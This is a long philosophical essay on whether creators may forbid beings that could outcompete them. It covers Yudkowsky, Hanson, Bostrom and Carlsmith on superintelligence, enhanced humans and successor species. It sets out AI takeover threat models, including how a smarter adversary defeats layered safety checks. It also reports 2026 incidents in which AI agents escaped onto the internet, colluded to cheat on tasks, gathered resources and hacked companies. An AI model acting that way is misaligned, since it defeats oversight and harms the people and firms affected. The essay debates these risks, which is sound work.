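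He dates the break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also written in 2008, he recalls working out what his 1997 designs would have done and seeing that the risk he had been willing to run would have killed him along with everyone else. He had understood that nanotechology could destroy humanity, but he had thought of superintelligence as too smart to go wrong. He had also compared himself with rival projects, and he now saw that even the most careful project could fail. He compares the danger to a landmine, since clever arguments for stepping on a piece of ground don't matter if there is a mine under it. He concluded that the only policy that would have saved him was refusing to go forward until he knew the ground was safe.

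That rule now supports his case for a ban, but in 2008 he applied it to his own project and still hoped to build a superintelligence once he knew how. He wrote the account himself six years after the event, and he says in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he distrusts his memory of the period. The emails from the 1990s confirm his enthusiasm, but not when it ended.

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a critic who reviewed Yudkowsky's book, describes him as a former evangelist for AI and superintelligence who "changed his mind very radically". This is accurate about his earliest and current views but omits the years in between, when he wanted a superintelligence built carefully. He was very confident in the 1990s, but his forecasts from that time were poor. He expected a nanotechnological war in 2010 and a singularity in 2021, and neither happened. Those failures are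 a good reason to discount his confidence now, but they are weak evidence about whether his current premises are true. He would reply that his old mistake was to press ahead on a best guess, which is what he accuses AI companies of doing.

### The Culture and the leading role

In *Amputation of Destiny*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky asks what would be wrong with a future in which superintelligence had gone well. His example is the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health and need no money. Benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and population centres.

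Yudkowsky's minor complaints include that people in the Culture play difficult games with no lasting consequences and don't become more intelligent as they age. His main complaint is the Minds, and he explains it with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch. Aslan musters the armies and beats the witch, so the plot doesn't need the children. People in the Culture are in the same position, because a Mind could do anything they attempt better and almost instantly. Banks writes that they justify their comfortable lives by the good works they do for less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do those better too.

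Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer Banks's Culture, with its wealth, health, freedom and everything else unchanged, without any Minds "around to usurp the role of main character". An imagined critic suggests that the real problem is that the Minds use people as pawns, which a better society would outlaw, but Yudkowsky says this isn't his point. The critic then accuses him of wanting to forbid all minds smarter than humans or keep them locked up, and objects that nobody could have the wealth without the Minds anyway. Yudkowsky answers that in that case the Minds are a necessary evil, something people accept to get other things they want.

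He denies wanting to forbid or chain greater minds. He believes that reality is large enough to already contain vast numbers of minds greater than his own, and this doesn't trouble him. He wants people to grow into Minds themselves at what he calls a "eudaimonic" rate, roughly one at which their lives keep going well. After that, they could create new people who start out as Minds, or whose temperament lets them live happily beside greater ones. He objects to putting new superintelligences next to people who already exist and who need to be needed. His conclusion therefore applies to minds with human emotions, which he says "shouldn't be competing on a level playing field with superintelligences". The remedy is either to keep the superintelligences out of that competition or to give the human-level minds different emotions. *31 Laws of Fun*, his January 2009 summary of the series, offers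 the same choice.

The argument rests on a preference, as Yudkowsky admits when he calls the reader's answer informative but "not conclusive". One reader disagreed beneath the essay, saying that the Culture needs its Minds because ambitious humans have always wrecked societies that suited everyone else. Another pointed out that among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind at once. Everyone else will then live beside a superintelligence that was born human, and this reader found it an odd moral stance to hold that person back because others aren't ready. One possible answer is to run subjective time at different speeds for different people, so that those who grow slowly wouldn't fall behind. But someone would have to control those speeds, and would then have much the same power as a Mind.

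### Starting with a machine that is not a person

Yudkowsky's solution in 2008 was to begin with a superintelligence that isn't sentient. It would have no experiences, so it wouldn't be a person whose place in the world others must respect. *Nonsentient Optimizers*, from 27 December 2008, gives one reason. A machine that models people in enough detail might create conscious minds and trap them inside itself, so its builders need a way to tell that a computation is definitely not a person. In *Amputation of Destiny* he calls such a test a nonperson predicate. He admits that he is confused about the subject, but guesses that making one powerful machine without experiences is easier than finding the general test.

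In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, he gives what he considers the strongest reason. He imagines that somebody creates a lonely, sentient AI, which hacks the internet and creates trillions of others, each a separate person. They aren't hostile. They earn their keep, pay for their living space and care about one another, but they also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. They then go to court for legal rights and try to register to vote. If humans grant the rights, they become a tiny minority in a galaxy that will be, in his figures, 0.1% devoted to a good life and 99.9% to cheesecake. If humans refuse, they become an aristocracy that imposes apartheid on trillions of peaceful persons.

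The cheesecake-makers outcompete humanity without stealing anything or hurting anyone. They win because they are numerous and have the same moral claims as everyone else, and once they exist, there is no decent way to stop them. Yudkowsky therefore advises, "Avoid creating any new intelligent species at all", until people, or some better decision-making process, can work out what that involves. Even a single mind might be enough, because a superintelligence running a trillion threads of thought could conceivably matter more, morally, than the whole human species. Starting with a nonsentient machine keeps the choice open, because builders can make it sentient later but can't undo the creation of a person.

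In *Amputation of Destiny* he adds that the decision isn't his to make. If he created a sentient superintelligence on his own authority, he would be deciding for everyone that humanity had passed on the torch, which he had been ready to do ten years earlier.

Building AIs without sentience removes the dispute over whether they should have votes and rights, but it does less to keep people from being overshadowed. A graduate student gets little comfort from learning that the machine that proved her theorem first felt nothing. *31 Laws of Fun* partly addresses this by calling for powerful AIs that are "neither sentient nor meddlesome". The second requirement matters more for keeping people in the leading role, because a machine that could solve every problem would have to leave many of them to people.

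Builders also can't be sure of meeting the first requirement. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss opened a January 2026 discussion between Yudkowsky and three other futurists by saying that no test for consciousness exists. He also believes that today's language models are already conscious, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). Whether or not he is right about those models, a company that can't tell whether its system is sentient can't knowingly follow the advice of 2008.

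### The argument that everyone would die

In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky asked what people should want from a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. He later argued that nobody can make such a system with present methods. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and they can't tell what its aims are from those numbers. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training but conflict with human interests later, when the system is far more capable and has new options. Such a system would use the world's energy and matter for its own purposes, and people couldn't stop it because it would be smarter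 than them.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky responds to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He argues that engineers can't correct their errors with a superhuman system by trying again, as they normally do, because nobody would be alive to learn from the first failure. AI took more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, he writes, and making superhuman intelligence safe, merely in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", could take at least half as long.

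Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who took part in the 2026 discussion, asked whether the danger was specific to today's technology. Yudkowsky answered that any "black-box" method, in which the builders can't see how the system reaches its decisions, leads to much the same problem. More also doubted that many AIs with different training would converge on hostility to people. Yudkowsky thinks they don't need to, because an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, treats you just as badly as an AI with one. This addresses More's doubt about convergence, but not his other suggestion, that a system might settle for enough instead of seeking the most it can get.

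Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and longtime Oxford researcher, defended a middle position at the same event. He compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together can stop most failures. He conceded that the layers would eventually fail but thought that enough of them might be good enough. Yudkowsky replied that his book isn't titled "it might maybe possibly kill you", which restates his confidence without defending it. He gave a better answer when he compared reading an AI's internal workings to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter. Layered safety measures work well against accidents because their holes rarely line up by chance, but an intelligent opponent can look for the place where they do.

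In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) reassess the book a year after its publication. They point to the summer of 2026, when groups of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in July began hacking other companies. By August, they write, outsiders had learned that events were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements implied. Their account weakens Kaplan's reading of the Hugging Face break-in as one model diligently finishing its assignment. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably contain or direct their agents, but weaker evidence for the last step of the book's argument, since these agents were not superintelligences and people did shut them down.

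The argument is about methods, so it supports a ban only until the methods change. In January 2026 Yudkowsky said that builders would have to go "very white box", using extremely different technology whose workings they understood, before he would begin to reconsider whether things could go well. He added that watching the field had made him much more pessimistic about people doing even that. He is therefore asking for a ban with a condition for lifting it that may not be met for decades. If somebody found a reliable way to align a superintelligence, the book's argument would no longer apply, but the objection to living alongside the Culture's Minds would remain.

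### What he would do in the meantime

Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and researchers at his institute have since drafted a treaty. He expects states to back such an agreement with force. When Natasha Vita-More, the fourth member of the 2026 panel, asked about countries that break it, he imagined North Korea building AI after the United States and China had agreed that nobody would. In his scenario, the two powers bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they are "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons".

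Yudkowsky would like people to use some of the time a moratorium provides to make themselves more intelligent. He told the panel that he has "some hope" for this, but none for any AI built from scratch. He argues that many humans start out friendly, and that you can check whether a smarter human is still on your side. Getting a small AI to say the right things today gives no such assurance about what it will do once it is vastly smarter than its makers.

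Sandberg has long favoured whole brain emulation, copying a human brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks like the original. Yudkowsky was fairly receptive to the idea. He described a hundred such copies, all "extremely paranoid", who modify one of the group, watch what changes, and proceed step by step until they either become superintelligent or can solve the alignment problem.

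He is probably right that a human mind is a safer starting point than an alien one, but the plan still requires a lot of trust. People can't always tell whether a friend with new power has stayed honest, and a copied mind that runs fast and duplicates itself could outcompete everyone else even if it was honest. The reader who worried in 2008 about the first person to become a Mind would have the same worry about this plan.

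### Does he want to forbid whatever could outcompete us?

Yudkowsky's hope for enhanced humans is the clearest evidence against the common summary of his view, that nobody may create a being able to outcompete its creators. If he held that view, he would have to oppose the hundred paranoid copies and people growing into Minds, but he supports both. In 2008 he also wanted a friendly, nonsentient superintelligence, which would have been more capable than any human.

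The summary is accurate about what Yudkowsky would forbid today. He thinks nobody can safely build a superintelligent AI with current methods, so he would ban every AI system that could outcompete humanity as a whole. The summary also partly fits his older essays, where he says that ordinary humans shouldn't have to compete with vastly superior entities and that people shouldn't create a new intelligent species until they understand what they are doing. He presents the first as a claim about what people with human emotions want and the second as caution about an irreversible act, so neither is a general law about creators and their creations. Miotti's definition of superintelligence is closer to the slogan, though it too covers only systems beyond human control.

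### One species succeeding another

In November 2024 Yudkowsky debated Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, for about four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Wolfram pressed him on what would be wrong with machines replacing humans, and on whether anything beyond human preference could settle the question. Yudkowsky was less concerned about the human species as such than about things people value that a successor might lack, such as consciousness and fun.

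Yudkowsky had already conceded the point about preference in *Amputation of Destiny*, where he writes that "there is nothing except our own preferences, out of which to construct the Future". He doesn't treat this as a reason for indifference, since human preferences are the ones humans have. His view has also changed most on this question since 1997. If one true morality bound every sufficiently intelligent mind, any superintelligent successor would follow it, and people could hand over the world without much worry. But if what people care about comes from being human, a successor with some other origin will probably care about something else.

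Sandberg raised succession again in 2026 with an example from biology. Natural selection optimises only for spreading genes, and it began with simple cells that did little except multiply. Those cells were in effect "paperclip maximizers", like the AI in a thought experiment that turns everything into paperclips. Yet selection "totally lost control" of their human descendants, who write music and use contraception. Sandberg suggested that AI might likewise produce successors far richer than its makers planned. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful but also "pretty horrifying", and that he doesn't want to bet on a blind process.

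The example supports Yudkowsky more than Sandberg. Judged by how well it spreads its genes, a species that uses contraception would count as a failure of natural selection. People approve of the result because it produced them. Humans who build a superintelligence would be in the position of natural selection, with no assurance that they would approve of what came next.

Yudkowsky told the panel that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is mostly true of the panel, since none of the four wants AI to wipe out humanity, but his own change of mind involved values as well as predictions. In 1998 he expected humanity's successors to be ethical and would have accepted the death of everyone alive to bring them about. By 2008 he no longer trusted that prediction, and he also gave more weight to the people already alive. When a critic in *Amputation of Destiny*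 says he cares too much about the "six billion squishy things" that happen to be alive today, he answers that he wants the future to begin with concern for the living and to continue that way.

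## Is the power to outcompete others a reason to forbid a being?

If creators may forbid anything that could outcompete them, a superintelligence's abilities are enough to justify banning it, whatever it would want. Yudkowsky doesn't hold this principle, but it is the simplest form of the moral premise behind a ban. It is also the easiest to test, because it applies to more than machines. If the principle forbids beings whom people accept or welcome, its defenders must give it up or point to a difference between those beings and a superintelligence.

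### Children who surpass their parents

Taken literally, a ban on creating beings that might outcompete existing people would forbid having children, gifted or not. Within about forty years, each generation takes over nearly all the jobs, property and public offices the previous one held, and the older people don't get them back. Most parents hope their children will surpass them.

A defender of a ban can point to several differences between a child and a superintelligence. A child takes about twenty years to grow up, and her parents help form her values during that time. She is one person among billions, can't copy herself, and needs other people's cooperation for almost everything she does. Her parents lose their place because they age, as they would if they had no children. A superintelligence would take a place that living people could otherwise have passed on to their children.

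People accept gifted children because those children gain power slowly and depend on other people, and the principle as stated ignores both facts. Ability isn't what separates them from superintelligent systems, since a child no cleverer than her parents who could make a million copies of herself overnight would alarm people far more than a single genius does. Irreversibility isn't a difference either, because parents can't undo a birth.

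### The proposed treaty against enhanced humans

More than twenty years before the campaign against superintelligence, the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a ban on beings who might outcompete ordinary people. *Protecting the Endangered Human* contains their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which countries could not join with reservations. Countries that joined would have to take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm whose genes someone had deliberately changed in an inheritable way.

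Much of the case Annas and colleagues make concerns physical and psychological dangers to the children, which they think justify the treaty by themselves. But they also argue that a rival species would be dangerous. They expect doctors who can clone people to go on to try to make better children rather than copies. If the doctors succeed, a new species or subspecies, the "posthuman", will emerge and will probably regard ordinary people as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people may see this coming and strike first. For these reasons, Annas and colleagues call such experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. On this argument, the outcome could be terrible even if the posthumans weren't cruel, because frightened humans could start the killing.

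The three also want to shift the burden of proof so that, under the precautionary principle, anyone who wants to do something dangerous must show that it will probably do more good than harm. They think the only way to do this is to outlaw the activity first, so that its supporters have to change the law before they begin. They say no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should make that decision. They accept that cloning could save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile. Their reasoning fits a conditional prohibition better than a permanent bar, and it resembles the Future of Life Institute's demand for both safety and public support.

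Their convention never became law. France and Germany did propose a UN treaty against human cloning, but on 6 November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to suspend work on it until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The UN later settled for a non-binding declaration. *Heritable human genome editing* discusses a binding rule on gene editing that some European countries already had, Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention of 1997. It permits changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if they aren't meant to alter the genes of descendants. Because the article bans heritable edits even when they would only prevent a disease, fear of superior rivals can't be the only reason behind it.

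### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies directly to the passage about slavery and slaughter. There is always a risk that one group will decide another is fit to enslave, Bostrom says, and societies have laws, courts and police to prevent it. These institutions don't depend on everyone having equal abilities. Peaceful countries already contain people who differ widely in strength, health and talent, and adding some enhanced people would widen that range.

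He also doubts that there would be two species. He expects many people with different modifications, whose abilities would overlap with those of unmodified people, so there would be no obvious way to divide into armies. He points out that even today the tallest 90% of people could kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't.

The example shows that a group with the power to attack others will not necessarily do so. It is less reassuring about groups that already think of themselves as groups. Tall people have short children and short friends, and they have no common cause. European colonists had a common cause, and the visible, inherited difference between them and the people they enslaved helped keep slavery in place for centuries. Whether enhanced people would be more like tall people or the colonists depends on how they lived, particularly on whether only the rich could afford enhancement.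 Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as "pie in the sky".

Bostrom also answers a worry he finds in the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, that recognising enhanced people as moral equals could lead infants or disabled people to lose their moral standing. He replies that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who aren't white without taking it from anyone else. This is a good answer about status, but a group with equal status can still be outcompeted. In Yudkowsky's story of the cheesecake-makers, humans keep all their rights and still become a tiny minority.

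Bostrom makes one exception to his tolerance. Anyone who planned to create, or become, a being capable of taking over the planet, alone or with a few others like it, would have to make sure that it had humane inclinations. He gives superintelligent machines as an example that might arise within decades, and says that their programmers should have to make a strong case that launching one is safer than the alternative. So for superintelligence he puts the burden of proof on the creator, as the treaty's proponents do for all inheritable changes.

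This exception follows from his defence of everyone else. Courts and police can restrain a strong person because no single person can overpower all the others together, but they couldn't restrain a being powerful enough to do so. The general principle rules out all enhanced humans, but a defender can permit most of them by considering how much power one of them, or a few acting together, would hold. The same test would exclude a human enhanced to the level of a superintelligence, whether genetically or by other means.

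### What earlier humans might have thought of us

Bostrom remarks that people today might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. We read and write, drive cars, buy food in supermarkets and live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. If foragers 12,000 years ago had managed to forbid any being that might outcompete them, modern humans wouldn't exist.

Foragers whose descendants became farmers mostly noticed little, because the change took many generations and each person lived among others much like themselves. Foragers who lived beside expanding farmers often lost their land, and sometimes their lives. A principle protecting the first group from their own great-grandchildren seems absurd, but the second group had a real grievance.

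The differences that matter here are speed and whether the losers survive, in person or through their descendants. If superintelligent systems replaced humans within a few decades, people now alive would be in the position of the neighbours, because the change would come in their lifetimes and their children would have no part in what followed. The economist Robin Hanson denies that last point, saying that the AIs would be our children.

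### Hanson's case that AIs are our descendants

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University and worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that evolution has made people fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them. But evolution, he says, also favours creatures that look after their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who compare AI to an alien invasion misapply the fear of rivals, because human-level AIs don't exist yet, and when they do, they will have come from us.

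The argument depends on Hanson's broad use of "genes" to mean whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. He says that most of these have been in human culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies from that culture, such as humour, friendship, music, law and liberty. When AIs help build better AIs, they will tend to pass these tendencies on, so AIs will carry your genes in his sense.

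Hanson insists that he means "descendants" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that Darwinian theory in its general form covers anything that tends to cause later things with a similar tendency, and that those later things are its descendants. Even a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles along has descendants, though friction soon ends the line. A novel that leads its readers to write similar novels can have a longer line. The idea has some merit, since a monastery can last for a thousand years by passing its way of life to newcomers, although its monks have no children.

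*Are AIs really our descendants?*, a 2024 post on a blog about cultural evolution, argues that Hanson confuses cultural with genetic inheritance. Readers of his own post made the more damaging point that calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people feel about them as they do about their children. People love their children because they know them, raised them and share a life with them, and few would feel the same about a machine because it met a Darwinian definition. Hanson calls hostility to descendants a "huge evolutionary mistake", but using contraception is an evolutionary mistake in the same sense, and most of us don't think it's wrong.

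Hanson also says that the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those who inherit more of your features, need your support most, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will meet these criteria well. But he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AIs would harm people's other descendants. An AI that let human children starve would fail Hanson's test, no matter how much of human culture it had inherited.

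Hanson's analogy with space has a similar weakness. He imagines an argument that nobody should leave Earth, because space is bigger and its settlers would one day dominate or even kill the people who stayed. He thinks it is a mistake to take sides before there are any space people, who would be our descendants as much as anyone else's. In brackets, he allows an exception for those who expect their personal descendants to be ill suited to space. Nearly everybody's biological descendants would be ill suited to competing with superintelligences, so the exception covers almost everyone. And people on Earth could favour neither group and still want to know, before the first ship left, how likely the settlers were to bombard them.

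Hanson argued in 2023 that AIs are unlikely to turn on us. He wrote that developers monitor and test AI agents in great detail, so a sudden inclination to kill everyone would be a radical change. That argument looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents began hacking other companies. He also wrote that AIs were at least decades from replacing people on most job tasks. That estimate looks much too cautious after a year in which AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, although most jobs have obstacles that mathematics lacks.

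### Values that would drift without AI

Hanson's better argument, which doesn't depend on calling AIs our descendants, compares them with future humans. *AI fear is mostly fear of future* assumes that culture can change people a great deal, that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived for 80 years would see 4,000 years' worth of change, about as much time as separates us from the Bronze Age. People would then live alongside human descendants who had unrecognisable values and more power than they did. On this view, anyone who would ban AI because its values might differ from ours should be just as afraid of future humans.

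Hanson made the point more sharply in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by the AI-risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He quotes their warning about machines that surpass people in everything from manufacturing to social charisma, then replaces the machines with "descendants", so that the warning reads like an old person's complaint about the young. He says parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, and he calls anyone who demands complete success a "value totalitarian", ready to hold back progress and concentrate power to get it. He still admits that such control should be considered as a possible response.

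One reader replied that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child wouldn't oblige anyone to treat it as a child. Another noted that humans have often differed from their ancestors but have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate them. In a note he later added to his post about fear of the future, Hanson asks readers how sure they are that human descendants won't kill the generations before them once cultures change much faster.

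Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in "Two Visions of Heritage", a post of 9 December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints it with their comments. Hanson describes what people inherit as a store of innovations in cells, minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industry, all of which contain beliefs as well as values. Competition adds to the store, and people come to rely on its newer parts, as when farming replaced hunting. He expects software copies of human brains to come next, followed by AIs that take over the content of those minds in new designs. He also expects values to keep changing. He says Yudkowsky instead imagines a small team of geniuses who build a god, and whose wisdom decides whether the universe becomes wonderful or horrible for ever.

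Yudkowsky rejected that description of his view and asked Hanson to name something good in his future that would still come about if almost nobody there valued it for its own sake. If there was nothing, he said, it would be worth taking almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it to be. One change he said he could accept was copied minds being only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them lived on. That is a small change compared with the ones Yudkowsky feared. And even if Hanson was only predicting this future, not endorsing it, people would still have to decide whether to try to change it.

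In the same post Hanson explains how people could survive as these values changed. He argues that future beings will need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and will probably enforce at least limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. A tiny share of a vastly richer economy would be plenty for "ancients" who produce nothing. Yudkowsky had written earlier that day that AIs would have no trouble coordinating "to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Both views have some historical support. Courts protect rich people who are too old or ill to defend themselves, but slave-owning societies upheld strict property law among citizens while denying it to slaves. Hanson later called the hope of a peaceful retirement "far from assured" if cultures change fast enough.

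Hanson (2025) returned to the argument when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, in which they say that training reveals little about what a mind will want once it has new powers and options. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he objects that this reasoning is too broad, because it would also be grounds to condemn any descendants whom selection or training had changed. Some people told him that AI might change faster, and he replied that what counts is the number of events the creatures live through, not the number of years. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape, but he sees little difference because culture makes people very pliable too.

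The reply about clock time overlooks that an older generation has to respond to change in its own time, and it can adapt to in a century what it can't adapt to in a week. On pliability, Hanson is right that cultures vary enormously, but people in all of them have the same kind of brain and body. Nearly all humans feel pain, need company and care for some children. An AI trained on human writing may acquire something similar, or may only imitate it. Shared biology is therefore a relevant difference between future humans and AIs. It gives weaker protection if Hanson is right about how quickly culture will change, and it can't be relied on if people begin to redesign their brains.

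### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's charge of prejudice as follows. People who worry about AI fear it more than they fear future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future without value. Hanson says neither belief is true, so the extra fear must be mere partiality for one's own group.

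Carlsmith rejects the accusation that Yudkowsky and those who think like him are prejudiced against machines simply for being machines. They are generally willing to care about a conscious AI's welfare, even if its mind runs on silicon. Some differences are also good reasons for fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you may try to stop him from gaining power, and tolerance has never required you to let him have it. Every ethical view draws lines of this sort, or people couldn't eat apples or own laptops. But it is hard to avoid the old error of treating harmless strangers as if they were as dangerous as Bob.

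He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have roughly human values because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. And he doubts that laws and social pressure would go on protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power. Yudkowsky raised the same doubts in 2008, and Hanson's examples of inherited culture don't remove them. An AI could fit into the economy without caring about the people it deals with, as a confidence trickster does.

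Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much human values will drift, but he accepts the forecast for the sake of argument and supposes that even without AI, our descendants would make a world that was worthless by our standards. He concludes that anyone who wants the future to have value should want people to exert more control over it. Hanson draws the opposite lesson. Carlsmith admits that the idea of controlling future people's values makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks Hanson is right to connect it with controlling AIs. He wants people who work on AI alignment to take that discomfort seriously.

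Part of the discomfort comes from mistaking the choice of which mind to create for forcing an existing mind to change. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who has moral principles. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds, however, that current AI training doesn't create a mind from scratch, so it raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

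He then considers the idea that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Almost everyone is glad that the process that created them didn't aim at somebody else. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too, so our gladness proves nothing. What matters is whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection and with full understanding. If somebody could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson says that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. In that case, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and it would be odd to copy their failure to prevent the change.

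By the same test, whether the foragers should have forbidden us depends on whether they would approve of modern life once they understood it, including its low infant mortality, factories and nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether they would, and the fact that we like being alive doesn't settle it. The test also gives "shared values" a more exact meaning, because successors can differ greatly from their creators and still pass it. Carlsmith's reply defends the fear of some AIs, but it doesn't support the general principle. Bob is dangerous because of what he would do with power, and people wouldn't fear a gentle person with the same abilities.

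### Three narrower principles

The test cases suggest that a defensible principle must be more specific about the danger. It could forbid beings that are likely to kill people, beings that could dominate people whatever their intentions, or beings that would displace people, even peacefully. The table shows what each rule implies. Here, "dominate" means that one being, or a few acting together, could overpower everyone else.

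| | Rule against killing | Rule against domination | Rule against displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who surpass their parents | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Genetically enhanced humans | Depends on the forecast | Allows, except for extreme cases | Forbids |
| Modern humans, as foragers might have judged them | Allows, except where conquest was likely | Allows gradual change | Forbids |
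| Superintelligence | Forbids while the risk is high | Forbids, even if it is kind | Forbids |

The rule against killing gives sensible answers in these cases. It allows children, although a few become murderers, because the risk from any one child is small and courts can deal with it. It also explains why Bostrom and the treaty's proponents disagree about enhanced humans, since he thinks a war is unlikely and the proponents think it is predictable. The probability that counts as "likely" should be lower when more people are at risk. A being with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people would cause 80 million deaths in expectation, so the rule should cover it even though it would probably kill nobody. Someone who accepts this rule can support a ban for as long as the danger lasts, but has no objection to the Culture's Minds.

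Without the narrower meaning, the rule against domination would fail, because almost any majority, such as the tallest 90% of the population, could dominate everyone else. With it, the rule allows children and modest enhancement but would forbid a kind superintelligence, for two reasons. Its makers may be wrong about its intentions, which could also change. And people who are safe only because a stronger being chooses to leave them alone aren't free, just as a slave with a gentle master isn't free. Solving alignment would remove only the first reason.

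The rule against domination has consequences that some of its supporters may dislike. It counts against the hundred copied minds that Yudkowsky would trust, unless others could still check them. It also forbids a government or company from using an obedient superintelligence to overpower everyone else, because the danger is unchecked power. But it might allow many superintelligences if they restrained one another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AIs needn't form a single side, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. Another commenter replies that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Even if the AIs stayed divided, people would be safe only if some AIs sided with them.

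The rule against displacement fails every test that involves humans. It would forbid the next generation, and it would have forbidden the farmers' ancestors from planting anything. A defender could limit the rule to changes that displace all humans permanently. That would allow children and most enhanced people, but it would also forbid a change that everybody wanted. Hanson's *AI is Acceleration* suggests a milder response, that people insure themselves now against losing their jobs to AI, though insurance wouldn't help anyone who had lost their say over the future.

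When people stand to lose their leading role, consent matters more than compensation. They may give up that role, as parents do when they hand over a family business, but nobody may give it up for them without asking. So the defensible part of the rule against displacement is the demand that people decide this for themselves, much like the demand Annas and colleagues made about redesigning humans. It doesn't specify how many people would have to agree. A simple majority could give up the minority's future, but if everyone had a veto, one person could block a change as important as farming, even if every other forager wanted it.

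## Would a ban wrong the beings it prevents, or make the future worse?

People now alive can accept or refuse a superintelligence, but the minds that a ban would prevent can't do either. Wood heard an argument at a summit that it might be unethical to keep sentient AIs from existing. This could mean that a ban would wrong those AIs, or only that the world would be worse without them. The second objection is more serious, because a choice can make the world worse even if no one who could complain about it ever exists.

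### Whom a ban could wrong

On one common view in ethics, an act can wrong only beings who have lived, are alive or will live. A superintelligence that nobody ever builds has no experiences and loses nothing, so a successful ban wouldn't wrong it, just as a couple who decide against a third child don't wrong that child. Most people who hold this view also think it is wrong to create a being whose life would be mostly suffering, because once it exists it has grounds for complaint. By the same reasoning, building a conscious AI might wrong it.

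On a rival view, usually called the total view, the value of a future is the sum of the good and bad in all the lives it contains, whoever lives them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a human future would contain 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and an AI future a trillion minds with a welfare of 80 each. The totals are 500 billion and 80 trillion, so the AI future is 160 times as good on this view. Someone who accepts the total view should then think that permanently ruling out the AI future would be a terrible mistake, even though it would harm no one in particular.

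The total view gives much less support to building quickly. If the better future could last a million years, a ban that delayed it by 50 years would remove only 0.005% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching that future by more than about 0.005 percentage points, which almost any useful safety research would do. So even on the view most favourable to machines that don't yet exist, the case against a permanent ban is far stronger than the case against a conditional one.

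### Stopping a mind that already exists

A system that might be a moral patient has a moral claim under both views once it exists. Deleting it may be close to killing, and keeping it locked in a computer to work for its owners may be close to slavery. A ban is therefore easiest to defend before any such system exists. Yudkowsky had a similar reason for wanting to begin with a nonsentient machine.

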